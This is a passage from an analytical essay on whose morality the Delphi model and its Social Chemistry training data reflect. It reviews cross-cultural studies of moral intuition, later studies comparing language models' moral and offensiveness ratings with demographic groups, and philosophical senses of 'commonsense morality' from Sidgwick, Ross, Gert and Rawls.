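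Neither study is about everyday life. People who disagree about the footbridge dilemma may well agree about borrowing a roommate's food without asking, and the reverse is equally possible.

### Do intuitions differ between groups?

Jiang and colleagues support crowdsourcing as a way to study morality by writing that philosophical intuitions are "surprisingly stable across demographic groups". They cite Joshua Knobe's 2021 review, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*. Knobe, an experimental philosopher, uses surveys and experiments to study what ordinary people think about philosophical questions. He had expected large differences between groups and says he cannot explain why so few appeared.

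Much of the evidence in the review concerns knowledge, free will, personal identity and the meaning of words, but some concerns morality. For example, a study of 14 thought experiments found that men and women gave very similar answers, including on whether a shipwrecked sailor is to blame for pushing another off a floating plank to save himself. But we can't infer much from this evidence about whether people in different countries agree about late guests or wedding invitations.

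Knobe can call a judgment "stable" even when people disagree about it, if the split is similar across populations. He reanalysed a large cross-cultural study that asked whether people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything. About 47% of participants said yes and 53% said no, and the split didn't differ significantly between world regions.

The difference matters for a dataset in which one person writes each rule. The table uses made-up figures for two acts and assumes that a randomly chosen American writes the rule for each.

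| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who call it rude | 60% | 90% |
| Indians who call it rude | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that an American agrees with the rule | 52% | 82% |
| Chance that an Indian agrees with the rule | 52% | 18% |

Hiring Indian writers would make the rule about act B far more acceptable to Indians, but it wouldn't help with act A, because nearly half of the people in each country would still disagree with the rule. If Knobe's result extended to everyday morality, the workers' nationality would do little harm, but a model that gives one verdict per question would often contradict a large minority in every country.

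In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) attack an earlier version of Knobe's argument, which cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants. They accuse him of cherry-picking those studies and list 100 others, with more than 40 million participants in total, that found demographic differences. Jiang and colleagues cite this reply too, but as a concern about the "competency of judges", which is not its main argument.

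The 40 million figure is misleading, as Stich and Machery themselves say. Nearly all of it is the Moral Machine's 39.61 million, which counts decisions, not people. Without the three largest studies, the total is still over 93,000. Many of the listed studies are about moral judgment, for example comparing Chinese and Western answers to trolley problems or looking for effects of age, gender and social class.

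The list does not show how large the differences are. One entry is a study of 8,778 people that found an effect of gender, but its title says that moral judgments are robust across variation in gender, education, politics and religion. Both can be true, because in a sample that large even a gap of about two percentage points can be statistically significant. Stich and Machery say some differences are small and others considerably larger, but they leave out effect sizes because not all the papers calculate them.

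In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that there are significant differences but argues that even the studies on this list show surprising robustness. The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests. Groups can differ in how strongly they hold a view without holding opposite views. Delphi has to choose between words like "rude" and "okay", so a difference in strength matters mainly when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

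Stich and Machery also say they know of no studies of racial differences in philosophical intuitions, so we can't tell from this literature whether it matters that about nine in ten of Social Chemistry's workers were white.

### Evidence from beyond Western samples

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), who introduced the term WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?*, reported that about 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries with about 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed studies that compared several populations and found that the WEIRD group was often at one end of the range.

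One of their examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Americans usually offer nearly half and often reject low offers. In some small-scale societies, people offer much less and rarely reject an offer. Whether people find an offer insulting seems to depend partly on where they live.

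The review gives good reason not to assume that 137 Americans represent everyone. But its comparisons come from many areas of psychology, including vision and spatial reasoning, and Americans could be unusual in one area without having unusual views on roommates.

*Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presents a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, developed with data from 25 populations. The researchers found that the old category of fairness contained two separate concerns, equality (giving everyone the same) and proportionality (giving people what they have earned). They also found that the foundations' relationships with one another and with other traits varied between populations.

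This kind of difference could easily affect everyday judgments. Suppose three roommates share the rent, and one has a much larger bedroom. Someone who thinks of fairness as equality may want three equal shares, while someone who thinks of it as proportionality may want the roommate with the larger room to pay more. Both would agree with Curry and colleagues' rule about dividing things fairly.

### How far people share common sense

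People from the same population also disagree with one another. Whiting and Watts (2024) measured how much in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 claims, ranging from physical facts to opinions and proverbs. Each rater said whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most other people would.

Whiting and Watts call a claim commonsensical if people agree about it and also know that they agree. The first part, consensus, is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. The second, awareness, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's view. A claim's commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two:

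$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}, \qquad c = 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the share of people who agree with the claim, $c$ is consensus and $a$ is awareness. If 90% agree and 70% predict this correctly, consensus is 0.8, awareness is 0.7 and the score is about 0.75. If only 60% agree and 60% predict it, the score falls to about 0.35, even though most people still agree.

Whiting and Watts also define a collective measure, *pq* common sense, in which a fraction *p* of people all share a fraction *q* of the claims. Everyone in the group has to accept every claim in the set, so adding people tends to shrink the set. They found no large group that shared a large set of claims. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Whiting's conclusion that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

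*Pq* common sense is a strict standard, though. Two people may agree on 95% of a thousand claims, but each further person who rejects a different 5% shrinks the set that everyone shares. A large group can therefore have a low figure even when any two of its members agree on most claims.

The most commonsensical claims were plainly worded, factual statements about the physical world. A 2026 follow-up, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, reports that people's scores were on average 9.38 points higher for facts than for opinions (95% interval 7.72 to 10.93). One example of an opinion is that you should never go on trips with anyone you do not love, which closely resembles a Social Chemistry rule of thumb. Nearly all of the dataset's rules are opinions in this sense, so they probably have less consensus behind them than the everyday facts people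 usually mean by common sense.

According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, the raters came from diverse demographic and socioeconomic backgrounds. But age and gender made no clear difference to how much common sense a person had by this measure, whereas social perceptiveness did. This fits Hu and Collier's finding that demographics explain very little of the variance in moral ratings. The study wasn't designed to compare countries, so it doesn't rule out differences between them.

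### Chinese and American norms for the same situations

In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (2023), CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues matched situations from Social Chemistry with similar ones from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and compared the norms attached to each. The resulting dataset has 3,069 norms, with labels for whether the Chinese and American norms support each other, contradict each other or have no clear relation, and a written explanation of each label.

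Some of the norms agreed and others conflicted. The researchers report that the differences fit an established theory in cultural psychology that Chinese culture puts more weight on relationships and obligations to others, while American culture puts more on independence.

These comparisons show that real disagreements exist, but not how common they are. The method requires similar situations in both cultures, so it leaves out anything that comes up in only one. People who answer questions on Zhihu aren't a representative sample of China, just as the Mechanical Turk workers aren't one of the United States. Two norms can also differ because the writers noticed different things about a situation. If one writer advises promptly repaying a loan from a cousin and the other advises against borrowing from relatives, both might accept both rules.

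The volunteers in the NLPositionality study rated the same items, which avoided this last problem. Those from the Confucian sphere matched Social Chemistry almost as well as those from English-speaking countries did, which is some evidence against a deep division between Chinese and American morality. But that group was small and not all Chinese. No published study seems to have had representative samples from other countries relabel Social Chemistry's rules in their own languages.

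### Three kinds of disagreement

When people in two countries give different answers about the same act, they may disagree about a principle, about how to apply a shared principle, or only about a local convention.

Delphi's training data covers cutting contact with one's parents. If the parents are critical and tiresome but not abusive, two people could agree on all the facts, including how much distress each choice would cause, and still disagree about whether to do it, because one thinks a child's duty to parents never ends and the other thinks adults may choose whom they keep in their lives. Their disagreement is over principle, so more information about the family wouldn't settle it.

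People also disagree about what counts as favouring one child over another. Nearly everyone would agree that parents should treat their children fairly. But if the eldest son will house and feed his parents in old age, leaving him the family home may seem like fair payment to one person and favouritism to another. They disagree about how to apply the principle, often because they live with different inheritance laws, pensions and expectations about who looks after whom.

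India's rule against eating with the left hand is mostly a convention. Many people there reserve that hand for cleaning themselves after using the toilet, so using it for food seems dirty to others. An American who learned this would probably agree that eating with the left hand at an Indian family's table is rude, since Americans also think it wrong to disgust one's hosts. Delphi's answer that the practice is normal therefore reflects missing information about a custom more than a different moral outlook.

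Delphi gets some conventions right. Jiang and colleagues report that it labels a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France but a rude one in Vietnam. They took the correct answers for these examples from online guides to etiquette and greeting customs, which describe a general custom but not how many people care about it. For example, an office worker in Mumbai who eats a sandwich with the left hand may not offend anybody, despite the custom against it.

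These kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Richard Shweder and colleagues found in the 1980s that Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Many of the Indians believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Critics argued that Americans who believed the same might also object. If so, the two groups share a principle against harming others and disagree only about the facts.

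Jiang and colleagues reject any sharp distinction between moral and conventional norms, so they included etiquette in the training data. One study they cite found that people in seven societies, five of them small-scale, tended to judge harmful acts less severely if they happened long ago or far away or a local authority approved. So people sometimes treat serious wrongs a bit like breaches of convention. The distinction is still useful here because different disagreements call for different remedies. A model can learn customs about using the left hand from a guidebook, but not the answer to a moral question such as whether adult children may abandon their parents.

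Nobody seems to have counted how many of Social Chemistry's items fall under each heading. Jiang and colleagues list topics such as having guests over late, not giving up a bus seat, playing Christmas music in November, ghosting a best friend and a roommate who denies stealing shoes. Judging by these, most of the dataset concerns convention and the application of shared principles. Few people anywhere would defend stealing from a roommate or being cruel to a friend, but people may differ about what counts as a late visit or how much explanation a friend deserves. Disagreements over principle are most likely in family conflicts, because these often set a person's own wishes against duties to relatives.

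The broad agreement that Curry and colleagues found is therefore only modestly reassuring about this dataset. Most of its rules probably rest on principles that people elsewhere accept, but the rules cover details that vary with local custom. Social Chemistry's instructions made this worse by asking for rules general enough to apply beyond the original situation. A worker in Ohio who thought it rude to arrive an hour late to a dinner party would write that rule without adding "in Ohio", and Delphi would learn it as a rule for dinner parties everywhere.

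## Whether later language models show the same skew

Researchers know roughly who the 137 people behind most of Delphi's rules were, but nobody has a similar record for general-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. They then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it to follow requests and to give answers that people or other models have rated highly. The resulting model's moral verdicts may reflect both the millions of unknown writers and the raters, so the only way to find out whose morality they match is to compare its answers with people's.

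Few studies compare later models' moral judgments with those of people sorted by race, age or education. Most recent work compares models with a crowd whose make-up is unknown, and the most detailed demographic comparisons are about other tasks, such as rating how offensive a comment is. Those comparisons should be treated separately from evidence about moral judgment, because someone can find a joke very offensive without thinking it was seriously wrong to tell it.

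### Dilemmas that divide people

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, one of the forums that supplied Social Chemistry's situations. Unlike Forbes and colleagues, they kept the full stories, reworded, along with about 32 commenters' verdicts on each. They asked ten models whether the behaviour was acceptable, once for every human verdict, and compared the share of each model's answers that called it acceptable with the share of commenters who did. If 60% of commenters and 90% of a model's answers call something acceptable, the gap is 30 percentage points.

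The average gap ranged from 23 points for OpenAI's o1 to 34 for DBRX, an open model. The models did well when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the gap for the GPT models rose to about 34 points, because those models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

This drift could appear even if the models' moral views matched the commenters'. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do. The result mainly shows that the models' answers vary too little, which is also a problem with Delphi's single verdicts. If older and younger commenters tended to disagree, a model that gave only the majority's answer would match whichever group was larger. Russo and colleagues could not test this properly because few commenters had stated their age or gender.

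The models' reasons also varied less than the commenters'. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, while the commenters' ten most common made up 35%. Autonomy came first on both lists, with 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar exaggeration in tests based on the Moral Machine. Larger models broadly share the average preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors, but they apply them almost without exception, while people's answers are more mixed.

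### The same dilemma in English and Chinese

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested 13 Western and Chinese models on 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given the story in English and supported them when given a Chinese translation.

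A model that reads a story in Chinese usually writes out its reasoning in Chinese too, so the change could come from the language of the story or of the reasoning. Li and colleagues tested each story language with each reasoning language to separate the two effects. Nine models completed all four combinations. On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the reasoning language changed the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by 7.2 points on average, and switching the story language changed it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

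Li and colleagues also counted the individual verdicts that flipped. The story language caused about as many flips as the reasoning language, or more, so the reasoning language doesn't change twice as many verdicts. Presumably the story language's flips went in both directions and largely cancelled out, while reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient.

There is no sign that this brought them closer to Chinese people's views. The models already blamed the narrator less often than the human labels did (39.6% against 53.6% on the Reddit dilemmas, and 29.7% against 50% on the Chinese ones), and most of them moved further away when they worked entirely in Chinese. But the 50% is a doubtful baseline, because Li and colleagues derived it from the benchmark's answer key, so it may reflect how they built the test more than what people in China think.

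Even the leniency may depend on the set-up. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that all but one of the models tested blamed the narrators of moral dilemmas more than people did. The two studies can show that a model's verdicts are unstable or differ from a crowd's, but they don't identify a demographic group whose judgments the models match.

### Agreement for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment*, a Slovene study by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), used 500 English items from ETHICS, which also supplied part of Delphi's Norm Bank. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. For three of the five types of item, they also chose reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items.

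In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says no because they stole the car. All three people and all three models rejected this excuse, but two of the people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model said it was morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), and the three models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

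The people often disagreed with one another about reasons too. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the number that either gave. On everyday moral cases, the overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so people shared only a little less of their reasoning with models than with each other. The overlap among the three leading models was much higher, at 0.69.

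All five annotators had a Central European background, and there was no comparison group. The high agreement therefore doesn't show whether people in other parts of the world would accept the models' verdicts. It does support the earlier point about questionnaires, that matching verdicts don't establish a shared outlook. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that models can reproduce people's verdicts on an act while differing from them about why the person did it.

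### Comparisons with named groups and countries

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 comparison is about law. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models what amount would be reasonable for each of 25 things, such as the number of minutes a police traffic stop takes or the number of hours a 12-year-old stays home alone. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. The models' answers tended to be closest to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

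Patel and colleagues call these results initial. Only about 250 people answered the same question as the models, so some of the groups must have been small. Some items also have little to do with morality. A reasonable interest rate for a loan depends largely on what banks charge, and people who know this may be closer to the models because they are better informed. That could explain part of the match with older and more educated people.

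Comparisons across countries show a clearer Western skew than the volunteers' ratings of Delphi did. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with people's answers to moral questions in two international surveys. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one multilingual model matched WEIRD countries best. Its answers varied with the language of the prompt, but not in a way that reproduced the moral differences between countries.

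These surveys include many people in each country, so noise in the averages is a less likely explanation than it was for the NLPositionality volunteers. But the surveys cover broad issues such as divorce and euthanasia, and a model could match Western opinion on those without matching it on everyday matters such as guests arriving late for dinner.

A model can match Western moral judgments better than those of other regions and still differ from the average Westerner. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral stories that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the Americans' answers than its smaller, less capable ones.

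### Ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) makes a much more detailed demographic comparison, though it covers ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text is rather than moral verdicts. It compares 43,402 ratings by 971 people, taken from data that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined, with the outputs of 23 open-weight models, eleven of them base models and twelve instruction-tuned.

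Occhipinti and colleagues compared the full spread of answers, whereas Santy and colleagues had averaged each group's ratings. In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment that attacked men who tell women what they can do with their bodies. The researchers recorded the probability that Meta's Llama 70B model gave to each answer.

| | 1 (not offensive at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
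|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The earth mover's distance treats the percentages as piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one row into another. It distinguishes the men from the women even though both average 2.5. Turning Llama's row into the men's means moving 1% from point 5 to point 4, then 53% from 4 to 3, then 43% from 3 to 2. The total is 0.01 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 0.97 steps.

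The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, when all the earth has to move from one end to the other. Occhipinti and colleagues divide by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, so that a higher score means a closer match:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|P_k - Q_k\right|$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of the model's probability on the first $k$ points of the scale, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's ratings on those points. Llama's score is 1 − 0.97/4, or about 0.76, for the men and 0.64 for the women.

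Averaged over the three tasks, the models generally matched white raters better than Black raters, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The larger gap is equivalent to moving about 36% of the probability by one point on the scale. Every model matched college-educated raters better than those with less education or those with graduate degrees. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Most base models were closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

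The sizes of the racial gaps are unreliable for much the same reason as in the 2023 study. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but every one of these models still matched white raters more closely than Black raters. The difference between 0.089 and 0.047 is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning halves a racial bias, but the order of the groups is fairly secure for the tuned models.

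The match with college graduates varies more by task. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to them on politeness, but nine were closest on offensiveness to people with a high school education or less.

### Content moderation

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for demographic patterns in how four small Llama and Qwen models rated harmful online content. They focused on cases where a model gave a text a rating that no human had given it. From these cases they built a three-number profile of the model's uncertainty. They built similar profiles for individual raters, then checked which groups had the most members among the quarter of raters most similar to the model.

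Only one of their four datasets had enough raters from different regions for this comparison. When they built the models' profiles from that dataset, each model was closest to a different group: women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, Indian men of the same age, young Arab men, and young Indian women. When they built the profiles from the other three datasets, all four models were closest to the women from Oceania and furthest from young men from sub-Saharan Africa.

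Lai and colleagues suggest that the second pattern comes from web text that the models have in common. But the differences are small. About 29% of the women from Oceania and about 22% of the young African men were in the nearest quarter, where 25% of each group would fall by chance. The results are also almost identical across models and datasets. With only three numbers in a profile, nearly any model might rank the raters in about the same order. These raters had not rated the texts behind the models' profiles, so the comparison doesn't measure direct agreement. The study did not cover race or education.

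### What recurs, and what it says about Delphi

The table compares the groups that matched best in 2023 with those in the two later studies that cover the same traits.

| | Social Chemistry and Delphi | Patel and colleagues | Occhipinti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Everyday moral judgments | Legally reasonable amounts | Politeness, intimacy, offensiveness |
| Race | White (US only) | White | White |
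| Education | College | More educated | College |
| Gender | Women and men about equal | Men | Women and men about equal |
| Age | People in their twenties | Older people | Oldest for most base models, youngest for most tuned ones |

White and educated people come first in all three columns. This could reflect group size, since they tend to be the most numerous participants and larger groups can match better for purely statistical reasons. But the order for race stayed the same when Occhipinti and colleagues gave each group the same number of ratings, and Alipour and colleagues had found a gap between white and Black raters without using group averages. The pattern for education has less support, since it reversed on offensiveness.

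In one of the later studies the skew is toward older people, and in the other it is toward both the youngest and the oldest, so they don't support the idea that language models generally reflect a young person's outlook.

These results don't show whose judgments Delphi matches. After learning from web text, later models were trained further in very different ways from Delphi. Such training can greatly change whose judgments a model matches. Instruction tuning alone shifted many of the models Occhipinti and colleagues tested from matching the oldest raters best to matching the youngest best. The tasks also differ, and a model's view of whether an email is polite is weak evidence of whether Delphi's view of cutting off one's parents is closer to a white person's or a Black person's.

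Later models that did not depend mainly on Social Chemistry's workers still tend to match white and college-educated people best. If Delphi does too, the reason may be its labellers, but it may also be the web text it learned from first.

### Telling a model whom to answer as

Users can try to correct a skew by describing the person whose judgment they want, a method known as demographic prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it by adding a line to the prompt that assigned the model one or two traits from race, age, gender and level of education. They checked whether the model's answers moved closer to those of people in that group.

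The profiles slightly helped 10 of the 11 base models. For instruction-tuned models they made almost no difference on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Their answers moved a little closer to those of white people and men, and further from those of women, Asian people and Black people. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

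This seems to be because the models exaggerate or invent group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were 0.003 above average, but the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Profiles generally brought the models' politeness ratings closer to people's, but mostly because the models had rated the emails as less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised the ratings.

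Demographic prompting doesn't seem to help much with moral verdicts either. Russo and colleagues gave models ages and genders, and in another version ages, genders and political leanings inferred from commenters' Reddit activity. The average gaps were 29 and 27 points, slightly larger than the GPT models' gaps without any profile. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* reports that such profiles changed how much blame a model assigned but not whom it mainly blamed. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* reports only weak effects of age, gender and student status. A weak effect isn't always a fault, since these traits predict little about what an individual will say.

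Naming a country may work better. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which doing so reduced cultural bias for 71% to 81% of them. But in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) found that models' estimates of a country's moral values are also skewed. They compared models' estimates for 48 nations with a survey of more than 90,000 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies, and the stereotyping was especially marked for the Middle East. The related paper *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* adds that GPT models generally overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated their concern for purity.

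Russo and colleagues had more success with values than with demographics. For each answer, they gave the model a few values to weigh, such as honesty or compassion, drawn at random in proportion to how often commenters mentioned them on that topic. The average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for the best result without this method. On the most divisive dilemmas, it fell from 31 to 5. Some of this improvement may come from making the answers more varied, since any method that splits a model's verdicts about evenly will do well where people are evenly split. Giving the models random values chosen without regard to what commenters had said would test this. The values also came from the explanations of the same commenters whose verdicts the models had to match, so the method has not been shown to work for people whose reasons nobody has collected.

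## What the skew implies for claims to commonsense morality

The Delphi papers describe the system both as a predictor of what a certain group of Americans would say and as a model of what people in general find right and wrong. A demographic skew counts against Delphi only under the second description, which requires judgments from a much broader range of people. A system can predict one group's answers well whatever that group's age or race.

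### How the claim narrowed

In the first version of the preprint, from October 2021, Jiang and colleagues used "commonsense morality" to mean principles that most people instinctively agree with, but did not say which people they meant. They never claimed outright that Delphi's verdicts held worldwide, but they made the general claim long before acknowledging, near the end, that the training data "primarily reflects the English-speaking cultures in the United States of the 21st century".

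The 2025 article puts the limit in the abstract and words several other claims more narrowly.

| | Preprint (2021, later revised) | Journal article (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Delphi predicts | People's ethical judgments | "the moral judgements of US participants" |
| What the Norm Bank represents | "people's morality and ethics" | The judgments of "particular participants" |
| Whose outlook Delphi mainly has | That of the United States | That of a subset of the US population |
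| Fit with other cultures | Some knowledge of foreign customs, with gaps | The same, plus "lower alignment with certain cultures" |

This is mostly a change of emphasis, and it is incomplete. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi's predictions "match" the crowd's labels, but in the same sentence they call the other models' matches "correct predictions". They then attribute a "limited inherent moral sense" to those models, which include GPT-4, although a lower score on this test only means less agreement with this particular crowd.

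### Four things "commonsense morality" can mean

Delphi labels ignoring a phone call from your parents as rude, but as okay if they abandoned you. Many people would call both answers common sense, but they could mean at least four different things by that, and the skew affects each differently.

In its most modest sense, commonsense morality is whatever most members of one society accept. If that society is the United States, an American norm about parents' phone calls still counts even if people in India reject it. A skew within the country would matter, and roughly nine in ten of Social Chemistry's workers were white. But the evidence that this distorted the labels is weak, since white and Black American volunteers matched the dataset about equally well after accounting for noise.

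A bigger problem is that most of the rules express one person's opinion, which may be unpopular even among people of the same age, race and education. Jiang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that it was an open question how a system could distinguish "generally accepted norms from personal preferences". Without an answer, Delphi is not a reliable guide even to American common sense.

"Commonsense morality" can also mean what nearly everyone in the world accepts. The skew weakens the claim most in this sense, because judgments from one country can't show whether people elsewhere agree. To show that a particular verdict isn't universally accepted, someone has to find a population that rejects it, as with eating with the left hand in India. Some of Delphi's verdicts are probably close to universal, such as those that favour helping relatives or returning favours. But the evidence for that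 comes from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, not from 137 Americans, and Delphi's answers don't indicate whether a norm is universal or local.

Philosophers often use "commonsense morality" to mean the considered judgments that people make before they adopt a moral theory. Henry Sidgwick examined these judgments at length in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), treated the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. Ross was not measuring majority opinion, so he would not have objected to a sample with more education than average.

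A sample from a single country might have troubled Sidgwick. He held that if someone disagrees with me, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in their thinking than in my own, I should become less sure of my view. A narrow pool of judges makes such disagreements harder to discover. The skew would therefore mean that nobody had done one of the obvious tests of the workers' judgments, which is to check whether people in other countries disagree, though it wouldn't show that the judgments were wrong. Social Chemistry is also poor evidence of considered judgment because the workers were paid to write short rules, as if for a five-year-old, and nobody asked them to think again.

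The American philosopher Bernard Gert used "common morality" for a system built on ten rules, including rules against killing, causing pain, deceiving and breaking promises. He argued that all rational people would want everyone to follow these rules, if they relied only on beliefs that all rational people share. He allowed for exceptions and accepted that rational people could disagree about them. A survey of current moral views can't refute this argument, whoever takes part, because the argument is about what people would endorse under those conditions.

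But Jiang and colleagues introduce Gert's system as the one that "most thoughtful people implicitly use" in everyday decisions. That is a claim about actual people, and data from more countries could count against it. Gert's rules also barely apply to much of Social Chemistry. Someone who ignores a call from their parents probably breaks none of the ten, so if the act is wrong by common sense, it must be in one of the other senses of "common sense".

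### Does a crowd make the system neutral?

A main reason Jiang and colleagues used a crowd was to limit the influence of their own values. In the preprint, they argued that people have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed some into a machine would be imposing their own choices, and that scientists alone should not make those choices. They were more cautious in the 2025 article, where they conceded that complete neutrality may be impossible. But they still saw a strong advantage in learning from many people's views of simple cases, because it reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgment.

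Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject this kind of defence in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to the preprint. They argue that a model that generates moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". In their view, the Delphi project confuses descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right, with normative ethics, which is about what is right. They cite, for example, tables in the preprint where the Delphi researchers bolded the outputs they considered approximately correct. In a purely descriptive study, the researchers' opinion of an answer would be irrelevant.

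The preprint contains an even clearer example. Delphi's answers were "it's okay" for running a red light in an emergency and "it's understandable" for stealing money to feed your hungry children. Jiang and colleagues discussed both answers as limitations. They accepted that society might overlook such acts, but wrote that a moral machine should avoid advocating anything unlawful. This may be sensible for a public demo, but it puts the researchers' standard above the crowd's.

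Choosing a crowd is also a value judgment, and it affects far more verdicts than choosing any one principle would. The researchers relied on workers in the United States, and that decided whose view would prevail wherever Americans and other people disagree. They also trained Delphi to give a single answer, so it would not mention minority views. Including a dataset specifically to counter racism and sexism was a good decision but not a neutral one.

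In a revised version of the preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. They point out that the World Values Survey has asked people about their moral views since 1981 and that nobody takes its reports as instructions. They also accept that any dataset of this kind will exclude some viewpoints.

The comparison with a survey suits the Norm Bank better than it suits Delphi. Readers of the World Values Survey learn which country the answers come from and how people divided. Someone who asks Delphi about mowing the lawn late at night gets "it's rude", without a country or a percentage. A survey that published a national average under the heading "Divorce is wrong" would draw the same complaint. Jiang and colleagues warn users that Delphi's outputs are for research, not advice, but the warning doesn't identify whose opinion users are reading.

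The neutrality argument is partly right. The researchers did not write the verdicts on 104,000 situations, and the workers must have held many opinions that the researchers did not. But using the workers' values makes the system more neutral only if the workers represent a wider range of people than the researchers do. A demographic skew therefore weakens the argument, even if most individual verdicts would be the same without it.

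### Rawls's competent judges

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics." Rawls proposed collecting people's judgments about particular cases, looking for principles that would explain them, and applying those principles to new cases. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a way of scaling up this proposal, which Rawls never carried out.

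But Rawls wanted only the considered judgments of competent judges, and he set out conditions for both. The table paraphrases the main conditions and compares them with what Forbes and colleagues reported about the work on Social Chemistry.

| Rawls's condition | Social Chemistry's workers |
|---|---|
| Judges have ordinary intelligence and knowledge of the world | Probably met |
| They are open-minded and try to allow for their own biases | Not tested |
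| They can imagine the interests of everyone involved | Not tested |
| They do not stand to gain or lose by the verdict | Apparently met |
| They have looked into the facts and heard each side | Not met: they saw one line, such as the title of a Reddit post |
| They feel certain of the verdict | Not recorded |
| Competent judges at other times and places have reached the same verdict | Not checked: all the workers lived in the United States |
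| They are not consciously applying a principle | Doubtful: their task was to write a general rule |

Rawls's conditions for a competent judge don't include nationality, race or age, so the skew doesn't disqualify anyone. The skew matters because Rawls wanted judgments that competent people at other times and places would share. A rule that careful judges in Ohio accept but equally careful judges in Punjab reject would not meet that standard, and data from the United States alone can't identify such rules.

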